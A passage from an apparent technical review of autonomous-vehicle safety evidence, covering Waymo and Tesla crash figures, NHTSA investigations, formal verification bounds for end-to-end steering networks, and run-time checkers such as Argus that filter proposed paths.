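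These results all measure Waymo's whole operation. Its cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, stay within a chosen area, and carry an on-board validation layer that checks the learned model's output. If that layer stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous plans, the model alone would be about 100 times as dangerous as the record suggests. The crash data are good evidence for a design that combines end-to-end training with independent checks, in the places where Waymo operates. They do not give a crash rate for the network alone or for another company's network.

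### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known figures measure the software and a supervising driver together. In November 2025 the company reported about 5 million miles between major collisions for North American cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), compared with about 700,000 for US drivers in general. The hypothetical car at the start of this section had the same supervised rate but would have crashed every 5,000 miles without a driver, so Tesla's software could have this rate and still be far from ready to drive unsupervised.

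The comparison is also weak because the US average includes much older cars and Tesla drivers decide when to use the system. A driver who switches it off before a difficult junction removes the riskiest part of the trip from the supervised total. Tesla partly addresses these problems by publishing separate figures for its cars when driven manually, and by counting a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The five-second rule covers crashes immediately after a driver takes over, but not those where the driver took over a minute earlier because the road looked difficult.

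Tesla accounts for most of the crash reports that NHTSA receives about level 2 systems. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this to the size of Tesla's fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. Some of Tesla's critics mistakenly count crash reports without dividing by miles.

Tesla's robotaxis would provide more direct evidence about the software, at least on trips without a safety monitor. The company put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. But Teoh and colleagues found that operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and US rules do not require it, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate. NHTSA estimates that there are about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would need only 39 days to cover the 3.9 million miles required for the simplest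 injury claim.

### The US investigations

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency moved it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall, according to Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining whether the camera-only system fails to recognise when glare, dust or similar conditions have degraded its view, and so warns the driver too late.

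By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more. In several, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. An engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes because the number of miles driven in such conditions with the system on is not public.

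In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

The newer inquiries into the robotaxis are at an early stage. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. A September audit, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), examines how Tesla certified a car without manual controls under the federal vehicle standards, rather than how well it drives.

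Waymo is under investigation too. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, is looking into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Establishing the cause of a crash

An investigator can learn a lot about a crash without looking inside the network. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second hits a stopped lorry, and the video shows that the lorry was in view from 150 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s² would have taken 52 metres, so the car could have waited almost four seconds before braking and still stopped in time. The investigator could then use the logs to check whether the system was on, whether it warned the driver and when the driver reacted. These facts matter a lot in a supervised car, because both the software and the driver had to fail for the crash to happen.

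Establishing why the car did not brake is harder. A pure end-to-end network has no object list to check, so the claim that the car never detected the lorry is a hypothesis about the network's weights. An investigator can partly test this hypothesis by replaying the recording through the network with the glare edited out. If the network now brakes, the glare contributed. If it still does not, something else in the scene was enough to cause the failure, or the editing itself disrupted the network's output. The replay usually requires the manufacturer's help and is impossible if the company has kept only its latest weights.

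Data from many crashes can support conclusions that a single crash cannot. If the crash rate in low sun is ten times the rate in otherwise similar conditions, low sun is very probably a cause, regardless of what happens inside the network. To make this comparison, the regulator needs the manufacturer's data on miles driven in each condition.

A regulator can also ask for a remedy without an explanation of the mechanism, because repeated dangerous behaviour is enough to identify the problem. For an end-to-end network the remedy may be new weights, which can be roughly checked by comparing crash rates before and after the change. Suppose nine crashes of one kind occurred over a certain distance. If the new weights changed nothing, a third of that distance would bring three more on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Seeing none is therefore reasonable evidence that this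 kind of crash has become rarer, as long as the weather and the drivers' behaviour are similar. The retraining may still have made other kinds of crash more common, which this check would not show.

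## Mathematical bounds on what the network can command

Every driving test, simulated or real, covers a finite number of situations. Formal verification computes limits that a network's output cannot exceed for any input in a set that an engineer has defined mathematically, including inputs nobody has tested. These limits are called certified bounds because a calculation has proved them, and the term does not imply that a regulator has approved the car.

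### Bound propagation with one ReLU

The usual method, bound propagation, starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can produce. Many of these units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

In an invented example, a network's only input is the strength of the fog, $s$, from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick). Its output $y$ is how far the fog moves the steering from its clear-weather value:
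$$z=2s-1,\qquad h=\max(0,z),\qquad y=s-h.$$
An engineer who tests only clear air and thick fog will find no deviation, because $y=0$ at both ends, but the deviation rises to 0.5 at $s=0.5$.

The simplest form of bound propagation tracks only the range of each variable. As $s$ runs from 0 to 1, $z$ runs from −1 to 1 and $h$ from 0 to 1. Since $y=s-h$, $y$ must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because they allow for $s=1$ and $h=0$ at the same time, which cannot happen.

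CROWN, a widely used algorithm, tracks the relationship between $s$ and $h$ by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $h$ is at least 0 and at most $(z+1)/2$, which equals $s$. So $y=s-h$ lies between 0 and $s$, which narrows its range to between 0 and 1. Splitting the fog range at $s=0.5$ then gives the exact range of $y$, 0 to 0.5. In the lower half, $z$ is never positive, so $h=0$ and $y=s$. In the upper half, $z$ is never negative, so $h=z$ and $y=1-s$.

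If the car can tolerate a deviation of 0.6, cutting the range turns an inconclusive result into a proof. If it can tolerate only 0.4, no correct method will certify the network, even though it passed both tests. A failure to certify can therefore mean either that the network is unsafe or that the bound is too loose. Finer cuts help to tell which, but they are practical only for a few inputs, because the number of calculations multiplies with each input. Cutting the range of each of 100 pixels into ten pieces would take $10^{100}$ calculations.

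### Describing a set of images

The main difficulty is specifying which images the proof should cover. Any grid of pixel values is an image, but *CAMUS* (2019) points out that few of these grids make sense and nobody can describe which ones. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". An engineer cannot define that set mathematically, because the images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

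Most verification work avoids the problem by taking one image and letting every pixel change by a small amount. This covers camera noise but not fog or night. Suppose nightfall darkens the road by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A set wide enough to include the night image must let every pixel change by 0.3 independently, so it also includes images where the lane markings vanish or false ones appear. No network could steer correctly on all of them, so the proof would fail whether or not the network drives well at night.

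*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes some image changes by their own parameters instead of by a limit on each pixel. To vary brightness by $b$ and contrast by $c$, the method replaces each pixel $x$ with $\min(\max((1+c)x+b,\,0),\,1)$. This formula is written as an extra layer of ReLUs in front of the network, so an ordinary verifier can handle it, and the set to be checked has two dimensions instead of thousands. On image classifiers, the method certified changes about 100 to 1,000 times larger than the same verifiers could using pixel limits.

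Fog is harder to reduce to a formula. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a standard physical model of fog, which matched images from the CARLA simulator fairly well. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the model. Simulated images in general have the same problem, because they can look realistic and still affect a network differently from the images they imitate.

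### The steering study of 2026

Ghalan and colleagues instead used CARLA to render a clear image and a degraded one from the same camera position at each position $p$ along a road, then blended them:
$$x_p(s)=x_p^{\text{clear}}+s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}}-x_p^{\text{clear}}\big),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$
The verifier then has one unknown per position, the strength $s$ of the degradation. They used fog, night and low sun, but left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random, so two images cannot represent it.

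They trained two small networks for each of two roads, a motorway loop and a city road with tighter bends. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Because larger networks are harder to verify, the team first trained a larger network of PilotNet's type and then trained the small ones to imitate it. The motorway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the city networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The networks control only the steering, while a separate program holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles an hour).

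The safety limit is based on how far the car can move sideways before it leaves its lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the simulated car is 2.164 metres wide, so the car's centre can move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to either side of the lane's centre.

The team worked out how large a constant steering error would use up that distance. A car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) turns at a rate of about $v/L$ times its steering angle. A constant error of $\Delta\delta$ therefore produces a heading error of $(v/L)\,\Delta\delta\,t$ after $t$ seconds. The sideways speed is $v$ times the heading error, and adding it up over $T$ seconds gives the sideways distance:
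$$y(T)=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$
They set $y$ to 0.668 metres, $L$ to 3.005 metres and $T$ to 1.85 seconds, which gives an error of 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of its 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The team compared this tolerance with the average change in steering over $P$ positions, because a single bad image does not push a car out of its lane. If $\Delta_p(s_p)$ is the change in steering at position $p$ when the disturbance there has strength $s_p$, they certified the network if
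$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_P}\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_p(s_p)\right|\le 0.0120.$$
The disturbance may have a different strength at each position. The team cut each strength range into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering change over each piece, which took a few minutes per road and condition on one graphics processor.

They also drove each network for three laps in each condition, at full strength. The distances below are the farthest the car's centre strayed from the middle of the lane:

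| Road and condition | Clear-trained, driven | Clear-trained, certified | Mixed-trained, driven | Mixed-trained, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 0.28 m | trivially | 0.12 m | trivially |
| Motorway, fog | 0.40 m | yes | 0.11 m | yes |
| Motorway, night | left lane | no | 0.26 m | yes |
| Motorway, low sun | left lane | no | 0.16 m | yes |
| City road, clear | 0.42 m | trivially | 0.40 m | trivially |
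| City road, fog | left lane | no | 0.59 m | no |
| City road, night | left lane | no | 0.30 m | no |
| City road, low sun | left lane | no | 0.67 m | yes |

The clear-weather results are trivial because the method measures deviations from clear-weather steering. In the other 12 cases, the bound certified none of the five networks that left the lane and five of the seven that stayed in it.

For the two networks that drove well but were refused, the team found actual patterns of fog and darkness, varying along the city road, that push the average to 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance, so a loose bound did not cause the refusals. No single strength applied to the whole road pushes the average over the tolerance, which fits the successful laps. But the positions are about 14 metres apart, and the fog in these patterns may change from thin to thick and back over that distance. Limiting how quickly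 the strength can change along the road would make the set of patterns more realistic.

### A failure between the tests

On the city road, the clear-trained network's average steering error in full-strength fog was 0.69 of the tolerance, so the network would have passed a check of that condition alone. At strength 0.41, however, the error reached 1.01 of the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 at strength 0.60. Both cases resemble the invented network with one ReLU, whose error was largest in the middle of the range.

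Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. Their own drives complicate this explanation. The car left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, although its average error there was within the tolerance, so fog of strength 0.41 did not cause those failures. The bound's verdict was correct, but checking average error against the tolerance had missed a real failure at full strength. The team has not yet driven the intermediate strengths, so nobody knows whether the car would also leave its lane there.

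The figure of 1.01 is also very close to the limit, which depends on $T$, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The team chose 1.85 seconds for $T$ from the steering error at which cars on the motorway began to leave their lane. Using 1.83 seconds would raise the tolerance by about 2% and bring strength 0.41 back within it. The low-sun figure of 1.87 is much less sensitive to the choice of $T$.

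Fitting $T$ in this way partly guarantees the perfect agreement on the motorway, although those verdicts stay the same over a range of $T$ whose upper limit is 1.7 times its lower limit. The city road is a fairer test because the team kept the same $T$, and there the bound agreed with the drives in four of six cases.

### What the average can hide

Averaging over a whole lap can hide a serious error on one bend. The city road has 133 positions, each 1.6 seconds after the last, so the average covers about three and a half minutes of driving. Suppose fog moves the steering by twice the tolerance at five positions in a row and has no effect elsewhere. The average shift is then 2 × 5/133, or about 0.08 of the tolerance, so the network easily passes. By the study's formula, the car would leave its lane in 1.3 seconds unless it corrected the error. Opposite errors on left and right bends can also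 cancel out in the average.

This may be what happened in full-strength fog, though it cannot be confirmed from the published averages. The team tried judging each network by its single worst image, but this test rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds would better match how the tolerance was derived, but it would need more closely spaced positions, since a two-second window would contain only one or two of the present ones.

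The tolerance also allots the full 0.668 metres to the disturbance, although the mixed-trained network already strayed up to 0.40 metres on the city road in clear conditions. That leaves 0.27 metres, which would justify a tolerance of only about 0.005. This helps explain how the network could be certified for low sun and still use up the entire lane when it drove.

Blending a clear image with a foggy one does not reproduce fog of intermediate density, just as a blend of day and night looks more like a double exposure than like dusk. Fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. If thick fog leaves 10% of an object's contrast at 50 metres, it leaves about 63% at 10 metres. Fog of half that density leaves 32% at 50 metres and 79% at 10 metres. A blend needs a strength of 0.76 to match the distant object but 0.56 to match the near one, so no single blend looks like the thinner fog.

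The certificates also hold only at 20 miles an hour, the speed used even for the motorway results. If $T$ stayed the same, doubling the speed would cut the tolerance to a quarter. The setup has no traffic, the network does not brake, and every image comes from one simulator.

Ghalan and colleagues emphasise how much a bound covers. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions would make $10^{133}$ combinations, far too many to drive. But because the average treats each position separately, the worst combination is the worst strength at each one, which an engineer could find by running the network on 1,330 stored images. The bound's advantage over this search is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

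### TaxiNet and images from a generator

Verifying the whole loop of camera, network and vehicle avoids both the average and the fitted constant. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) did this for TaxiNet, a network that keeps a small aircraft near the centre of a runway. TaxiNet receives a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple formula turns these estimates into steering.

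They described the images with a second network, a generator, trained on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers, which account for differences between images taken at the same position, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives one network that has only four input numbers, few enough for a verifier to handle, and outputs a steering command.

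The proof then follows the aircraft over time:

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat from those cells.

If the aircraft starts on the runway and points within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of cells it could occupy shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line and stays there. A separate calculation identifies the starting cells from which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway. These include cells at every distance from the centre line, as long as the heading error is fairly small. The proof is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, because it may not have time to turn back.

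This result is stronger than a bound on average steering because it accounts for how each command changes the next image. A lasting error at one point would show up as a path that leaves the runway. But the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. One version of the generator rarely drew the centre line's dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of what the camera sees.

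Katz and colleagues checked for such gaps by computing how far each training picture was from the nearest image the generator could make. They chose a generator with small distances, but the verification does not cover even a closely matched picture, since TaxiNet might respond differently to the real one. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after early results showed strange images at the edges. This barely changed the distances, but it means they adjusted the set of images after seeing the verifier's results. The training pictures all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day for later work.

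### From taxiing to emergency braking

Later researchers applied the approach to a car braking for a stationary obstacle. Cai and colleagues tightened the bounds by computing them over several time steps together. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final region was 175% larger than theirs. On the braking problem, the older method could not prove any starting state safe.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a generator's extra numbers have no physical meaning, so engineers have to allow wide ranges that include values producing images no camera would take. They removed these numbers and generated exactly one image per state. This gave much tighter bounds, but the proof no longer covers changes in light or weather.

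Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, proposed a compromise in which each extra number is a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the lighting. This makes it much clearer what a proof covers. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one:

| Image model | Proved safe | Failure found | Unsettled | Computing time |
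|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator from Cai and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

Even with images of only 32 by 32 pixels, settling two starting quantities for one obstacle took about six weeks of computing time on one powerful processor. The new model reproduces the simulator's images more faithfully than the older generators. However, Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces, and they have not yet trained it on images from a real camera.

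### Network size

The largest network in the 2026 steering study has roughly as many ReLUs as its PilotNet-type teacher network. TaxiNet and its generator together have about 203,000 weights (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), similar to PilotNet's 250,000 in 2016. The motorway planner in Naumann and colleagues' scaling study had 18.4 million weights, and vision-language-action models typically have billions.

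Verification tools can process larger networks if the set of inputs is simple enough. Most of the test problems listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) involve networks with at most a few million weights, but one involves an image classifier with 138 million. The tools have to show that its classification stays the same when pixels change, in some cases only one pixel, which is much easier than showing that a car stays in its lane.

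The type of network matters as well as its size. Many current driving networks use attention, which multiplies values computed from the input by one another, and verifiers bound such products loosely. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle, giving each 10 GPU-hours. They verified 120 cells with a conventional network of 98,000 weights, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million weights. The largest network was more than twice as accurate as the others, so choosing a network that is easier to verify could mean accepting less accurate distance estimates.

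The tools are improving quickly. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Faster tools will handle larger networks, but they will not solve the problem of describing the images.

### What a bound adds to a safety case

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) uses formal verification as one of several pieces of evidence in a safety argument, assuming that engineers can specify the relevant knowledge formally. In the paper's example, a network in a cruise control system receives up to ten boxes around detected vehicles and chooses which vehicle to follow. The verifier checks that it never chooses an empty slot. The assumption holds here because the inputs are boxes, and engineers can describe every possible one. Many programs in a modular pipeline have inputs like this, but a pure end-to-end network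 receives only pixels.

For an end-to-end network, a bound can support a claim such as "For every blend of the clear and foggy images recorded at these 133 positions, fog changes the average steering by no more than 0.0120." To get from there to "the car stays in its lane in fog", the safety case needs evidence for several further claims:

- The blends affect the network as real fog in the ODD would.
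- A small average deviation keeps the car in its lane.
- The network steers well enough in clear weather.
- The verification software is correct.

The full-strength fog laps are a defeater for the second claim. TaxiNet's closed-loop proof would not need that claim but would need a much stronger version of the first, covering every image the vehicle might capture at every position it might reach. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) splits this into verifying a model of the system and then validating the model where the system will operate.

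Verification software can also have bugs. One entrant in the 2026 competition produced invalid counterexamples because of a late bug, and the rules deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. An assessor with access to the weights could repeat the calculation with another team's verifier.

A developer can recompute bounds after every retraining, which is a clear advantage over road miles. In the steering study, this takes minutes and needs no new driving, as long as the stored images still represent what the car encounters. A failed check is also useful because it can direct testers to a specific condition. For the clear-trained network on the city road, the obvious next test is a drive in fog at strength 0.41.

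## Independent checks on what the network proposes

A run-time checker is a separate on-board system that accepts, changes or rejects each path the network proposes before the car follows it. It judges one path at a time in the traffic around the car, which is a narrower job than proving something about the network for every image in a predefined set. A typical checker rejects a path if the car would hit an object on the checker's own list of nearby objects. Guan and colleagues note that it can also reject paths that leave the drivable area, break the speed limit or depart from the route.

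### Input monitors and fallback manoeuvres

An out-of-distribution monitor checks the network's input instead of the path it proposes, and warns when the input is unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues mention one kind that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary streets rebuilds them well and unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large difference between the original image and the rebuilt one triggers the warning.

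A scene's unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate danger. A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes might react to a carnival float on a clear road but miss a pedestrian in plain view whom the network ignores. The monitor can signal when the car should slow down, but it does not check where the car is about to go.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a study of run-time supervision, tested a related monitor that slowed the car when the network's scores for its candidate paths were too close together. On 160 simulated routes, the success rate fell from 63.8% to 46.3%. In one case, the car hit a pedestrian because the warning did not last the three consecutive updates needed to trigger braking.

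If the checker rejects a proposed path, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes this as a deliberate transition to a safe final state, such as a stop at the roadside. Some methods ensure that a fallback is always available by accepting a new path only if the car could still reach a safe stop from it. If the next proposal fails the check, the car follows the stopping path that the checker has already verified.

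### Moving the safety claim to the checker

A pure end-to-end network has no separate parts among which engineers can divide a safety goal. Adding a checker creates two parts, with the proposed path as the interface between them. A crash then requires the network to propose an unsafe path and the checker to accept it. The developer has to show only that the network rarely proposes an unsafe path, rather than that the network is safe. The harder claim is about the checker, and engineers can write a requirement for it, such as "reject any path that passes within half a metre of a person".

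This argument has four premises:

1. The checker detects the hazard.
2. The checker does not tend to fail in the same situations as the network.
3. The checker acts in time.
4. The car has a safe alternative to the rejected path.

The checker can have little time to act. If a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, stopping at 8 m/s² takes 14 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, for the checker to detect the pedestrian, reject the path and apply the brakes.

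### How many unsafe paths the checker must catch

Suppose a network proposes an unsafe path once every 10,000 miles, and the developer's target is at most one crash per 100 million miles. If every unsafe path would otherwise cause a crash, the checker can miss only one in 10,000, so it has to catch 99.99% of them.

To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers need to show that the checker catches about 30,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. If they wait for the network to produce these on the road, they will need 300 million miles, the same distance they would need to test the whole car. The checker saves testing only if engineers can create the unsafe proposals themselves. For example, they could take recordings of pedestrians crossing the road and give the checker paths that would hit the pedestrians. These tests would stay valid when the network is retrained, as long as the checker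 does not change.

However, planted paths do not test independence. The network's real mistakes are likely to cluster in scenes where people are hard to detect, and the checker may have trouble in the same scenes. Let $u$ be the rate of unsafe proposals, $c$ the share of them with a cause that also disables the checker, such as low sun shining into a camera they share, and $m$ the checker's miss rate for the rest. Then
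$$\text{crash rate}=u\,\big[c+(1-c)\,m\big].$$
With one unsafe proposal per 10,000 miles and $m$ at one in 10,000, a small value of $c$ is enough to ruin the result:

| Share of unsafe paths with a common cause | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 50 million |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million |
| 1% | 990,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 |

Improving the checker barely helps unless it reduces the failures that the checker and the network share. If these common causes account for 1% of unsafe paths, even a checker that catches all the others allows a crash every million miles.

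False alarms are the other drawback. At ten proposals a second and 25 miles an hour, the checker evaluates 1,440 paths per mile. If it wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, it raises a false alarm about every 700 miles, or 14 false alarms for each unsafe path. If another car rear-ends the vehicle in one of every 10,000 of these unnecessary stops, false alarms alone cause a crash about every 7 million miles, which is 14 times the target rate. A checker that brakes only after several rejections in a row raises fewer false alarms but brakes later.

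*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making the safety filter stricter when the driving network is less confident. In preliminary tests with small-scale racing cars, this matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter within the ODD and the safety of the strictest one outside it. The drawback is that the filter is most lenient when the network is confident, even if the network is wrong.

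### Argus

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a checker and fallback driver that can be attached to different end-to-end networks. It works in four steps:

1. A separate network turns the camera images into an overhead map of vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles and stop signals.
2. A program projects everything three seconds ahead. It assumes that vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering and that pedestrians keep walking as they are. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the boxes around other vehicles to as much as twice their size.
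3. The program records a hazard if the car's planned movement leads to a collision that is not receding, or past a stop signal without stopping. It also records one if the car is stuck.
4. If hazards persist, the fallback driver takes over. It looks for a way around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a car-following formula. The network gets control back after a run of clear checks.

The team tested Argus in the CARLA simulator with TCP, UniAD and VAD, all trained on the Bench2Drive recordings. They also ran it with the true positions of everything in the simulation, to find out how much perception errors mattered. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, they found:

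| Network | Success rate, alone | Success rate, with Argus | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with Argus | Collisions per km, with Argus and true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Wang and colleagues report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations. That figure is the average of six reductions, for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling on each of two benchmarks. On Bench2Drive, collisions fell by 51% and stalling by 75%. On the other benchmark, a set of 20 long routes, no network completed any route successfully, with or without Argus.

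Even with true positions, about four collisions per kilometre remained, so these must have causes other than perception, such as poor predictions, late takeovers, bad driving by the fallback or mistakes by other drivers. The team's formal safety guarantee assumes accurate perception and dynamics, but real drivers do not hold their acceleration and steering constant for three seconds.

Argus had a recall of 94.2%, meaning that it took over within the three seconds before that share of violations. Even if each of those takeovers had prevented the violation, a network with one unsafe proposal per 10,000 miles would still crash about every 170,000 miles, because Argus would miss the other 5.8%. Argus's precision was 63.9%, so more than a third of its takeovers were unnecessary.

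In a comparison on ten routes with UniAD, the success rate depended heavily on how quickly Argus took over:

| Takeover rule | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazardous check | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 4 of the last 5 checks | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 8 of the last 10 checks | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The hazard monitor takes about 365 milliseconds per check, nearly all of it to build the overhead map. The added computing load looks modest because the monitor runs in parallel with the driving network, but on a real car four checks in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, twice the time available in the example of the pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The fallback driver's formula also uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road, so its settings would have to change outside the simulator.

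### Braking and finding another way

A checker that can only brake may prevent a crash but leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* measured this by adding one component at a time to SparseDriveV2, a camera-based driving network. The tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 200 short routes that pairs familiar hazards with versions using unfamiliar objects and layouts.

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
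|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based check, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrections to the checker's list of objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule-based check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because braking does not get a car past an obstacle. For the recovery manoeuvres, a vision-language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) chooses an action such as creeping forward, reversing or going round. A program turns the choice into a path, which must then pass the check. Adding these manoeuvres raised the success rate by over nine points but nearly tripled the collisions, because a car that starts moving again can hit something. The model takes seconds to decide, so it can help a stopped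 car but not one about to hit a pedestrian.

The study's checker is not fully independent of the networks it was tested with. Its object detector comes from one of them, BridgeDrive, with extra modules for pedestrians and static obstacles. The full system eliminated about 54% of UniAD's failed routes and 55% of SparseDriveV2's, but only 35% of BridgeDrive's. Blind spots shared by BridgeDrive and the checker could explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that BridgeDrive drives best of the three and its remaining failures are harder to fix.

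A checker must also be able to overrule the network. When *AutoAgent0* tested a filter based on the RSS safe distance, the success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. The filter's braking requests took effect only if they scored higher than the network's path, and the score rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the filter issued a braking request, but the network's path scored higher and the car collided. The result is therefore better evidence about the scoring than about RSS.

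*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler checker for a network called TFv6. Five rules set limits on the throttle, brake and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. If the network's command breaks a limit, the checker substitutes the closest command that obeys them all. Engineers can trace each correction to the rule that caused it.

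On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. On familiar routes, the success rate fell by one percentage point. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, because the guard can slow the car but not speed it up.

Halving pedestrian collisions falls far short of preventing 99.99% of them. One possible reason is that the guard gets most of its information from TFv6 itself, including its detected objects, its map and its planned path. If TFv6 fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard's pedestrian rule isn't triggered. The exception is radar, which the guard uses to find solid objects without having to recognise them. In one test TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car.

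Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also show what happens when there is no safe alternative. When TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command would take the car out of it, so the guard stopped the car there. This counted as a timeout in the simulator, but on a real road a car stopped in the oncoming lane could cause a collision.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has a validation layer, which it calls "non-negotiable", that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company rejects pure end-to-end systems partly because even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and a moving car cannot try again after an error.

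But the validation layer is also "AI-based". Waymo says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so Thirumalai's concern about AI models applies to it too. Part of the safety claim now depends on this second learned system instead of the driving network.

Some learning is hard to avoid in a checker, since it has to find pedestrians before it can enforce a safe distance from them. A learned checker can also be easier to test than a learned driver, because it only accepts or rejects a given path. Testers can label thousands of paths as safe or unsafe and count the checker's mistakes. But they have to repeat the count whenever Waymo retrains the checker, and nobody can write a complete specification for its perception.

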